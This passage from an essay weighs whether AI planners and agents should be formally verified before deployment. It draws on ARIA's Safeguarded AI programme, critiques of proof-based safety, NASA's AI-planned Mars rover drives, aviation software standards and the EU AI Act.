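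The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a planned competition to develop specialised AI for the workflow because general models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought many of the required abilities would soon arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the updated thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for this work now goes to open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme will focus first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

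The change reflects the pace of AI development and the prospects for agreement, so it does not refute the argument for requiring verification before deployment. But the programme no longer relies on governments adopting such a rule.

### Proof as an aid to adoption

Abdulaziz and Kurz claim more modestly that, because many applications of planning are safety-critical, making planners more trustworthy could be important in getting people to use them. On this view, a buyer can weigh a proof against testing and certificates, considering the cost of each.

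A strict requirement for planners could be excessive. Madagascar can wrongly answer "no plan", but a hospital could use such a planner safely by validating every plan it returns and never treating "no plan" as a reason to suspend a rule. Staff would occasionally have to carry medicine by hand, but the hospital would benefit from the planner's speed.

Abdulaziz and Kurz do not test whether verification increases adoption. It could do so by satisfying engineers, insurers or regulators.

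### Proofs and the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so they cannot provide strong guarantees about what AI systems will do in the world. His main example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool, PropCheck, to check the software for internal flaws, but they did not prove anything about the descent or about a defective transistor in the computer.

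Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. If each failure had one cause, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to 40%, a worthwhile improvement that would still leave four fifths of the failures.

He is particularly sceptical of proofs that involve living things. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. He concludes that nobody will soon prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. Even with such a proof, a buyer would need to know that the actual machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann lists this last difficulty among the open problems for ARIA's programme.

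#### Replies to Dickson

Dickson thinks advocates are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a safety specification can contain probabilities, so a guarantee may state only that harm is sufficiently unlikely.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers the DNA example in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences; the proof would then show that the machine can make nothing else. This is much easier than calculating which sequences are harmful, but it leaves the board responsible for the list. The hospital is likewise responsible for its isolation-room rule, since a model checker can enforce the rule without any information about infections.

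Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. Suppose the hospital's lift takes 40 seconds on average. A model in which it always takes exactly 40 seconds is wrong on most trips, but one in which it takes between 20 seconds and 5 minutes, or never comes, is correct, though vague. If a plan obeys a rule in all these cases, lift delays and breakdowns cannot make it break that rule.

The disadvantage is that fewer claims remain provable. If the lift may never come, no plan can guarantee delivery within ten minutes. A plan can still guarantee that the robot never carries medicine through the isolation room, because the robot can wait. Commenters on Ammann's post doubt that such models can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful, especially for human psychology. Their case is strong for psychology, but a lift's behaviour is much easier to describe.

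Dalrymple and colleagues offer two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and a good reason to write a model even when no proof follows. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because an AI could cause great harm without accurately predicting that harm, and a model implicit in a neural network is of little use to a checker.

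The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Dickson supports proofs about software and expects formal methods to make vehicles safer. Ammann claims only that research on guarantees deserves serious investment, not that guarantees will solve every problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, also favours using AI to write verified software, though he denies in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this can replace other work on AI safety. For the hospital, the critics' objections mean that a proof can support a claim about the plan but cannot guarantee that the patient will be safe.

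### What NASA checks

An onboard spacecraft planner turns high-level goals into detailed commands. Smith and other NASA researchers argue that someone must verify that these commands achieve the goals without harming the spacecraft. They say that engineers typically rely on tests, but that model checking offers much greater confidence because its coverage is exhaustive or at least measurable. The deadlock in Remote Agent had already shown that a rare fault can go undetected through thousands of test runs.

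The published accounts of the first AI-planned drives on Mars mention no formal proof. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes drives of 210 and 246 metres on 8 and 10 December 2025. Claude, an Anthropic language model that can also analyse images, planned the routes. It used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then generated waypoints, the fixed points between which the rover drives.

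Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers supplied Claude with data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's own language.

The engineers then ran the plan's commands on a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. They tested whether the commands suited the flight software and predicted where the rover would be and what hazards it might meet. Rover drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. In a narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.

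JPL said in its announcement that the route was created without input from human route planners. According to Anthropic, people did not draw the original route but changed it before the rover drove.

Claude had not seen the ground-level images. A formal check of its route against the orbital map would not have used them either, so the route might have passed without the drivers' correction. The check could still have been useful for simpler rules, such as keeping every segment away from mapped boulders and below a maximum slope.

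Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often such plans fail. Even if each drive had an independent 78% chance of failing, both would succeed about 5% of the time. Errors can also be permanent. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. JPL had good reason to rely on its drivers, who know the terrain and can judge a route of a few hundred metres. A hospital would not get the same protection by asking nurses to approve plans they do not understand.

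### What standards and the law accept

Aviation regulators have long had to approve software whose failure could kill people. The main standard for this software, DO-178C, sorts it into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Developers have to trace requirements to the code and provide evidence from reviews, analyses and tests. The standard does not require them to demonstrate a numerical failure rate, which would be subject to the limits that Butler and Finelli describe.

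At level A, tests must show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. If the hospital robot may enter the isolation room only when the lift is out of service and a nurse has approved, three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails, and one where only the second fails. These tests cover this decision thoroughly, but they do not cover every possible sequence of decisions.

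A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal analysis instead of reviews and tests to meet some objectives. They must show that the method is sound, state its assumptions, and still test the software on the actual hardware. Aviation rules therefore accept proof as evidence but do not generally require it before deployment.

These rules are hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning by asking for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the trained model's behaviour. Formal methods are one possible source of such evidence, alongside testing.

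From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The Act does not require a formal proof, although a provider could include one in its documentation. Other duties that start to apply on that date cover risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, and suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers may assess their own compliance.

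The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that prioritise emergency patients, but not robots that carry medicine along a corridor. Such a robot could still count as high-risk if its AI is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess.

The Act expects human overseers to understand a system's limits and to be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Awareness alone will not help a nurse find an error in a long plan, so a formal check could make her oversight more realistic.

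### Where the argument applies

Whether the argument supports a requirement depends on which of its assumptions hold in a particular deployment.

| Deployment | Assumption in doubt | Reasonable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot with a well-maintained domain model | none | check every plan for validity and safety rules before the robot moves |
| Automatic control of aircraft or vehicles | whether the model covers enough of the physical world | prove the critical safety rules, and test the model and hardware |
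| Rover route reviewed by specialists | users cannot judge the plan | simulation and expert review, with formal checks for simple rules |
| Dinner menu or weekly schedule | errors are costly | none, though a quick check may save time |
| Language-model agent with unrestricted tools | adequate checks exist | formal checks on a few irreversible actions, and restricted access to the rest |
| Robot guiding people out of a fire | waiting is safer than acting | verify a set of plans in advance |

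The case for requiring verification is strongest for the hospital robot. It has few possible actions, its users cannot reliably judge long plans, and a rejected plan usually causes only a delay. The hospital should apply the requirement to each plan, so that it can use any planner, including a language model. It also has to review the domain model whenever it changes the lift, the wards or the robot. Otherwise, plans could pass every check even though the model is out of date.

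For control software, a verification requirement can focus on the rule whose violation would be worst. The ACAS X proof, for example, covered collisions but not the number of unnecessary alerts, which was left to other methods. Tests are still needed to check whether pilots and aircraft behave as the proof assumes.

The argument supports requiring proof for particular actions, but not for everything an open-ended agent might do, because nobody can yet state or check a proof that broad. For example, an agent that manages a hospital's supplies could draft orders freely, but a payment would go through only if a checker confirmed the supplier, the amount and the approval. If an action is irreversible and nobody can write a rule for it, the agent should not be able to take it alone.
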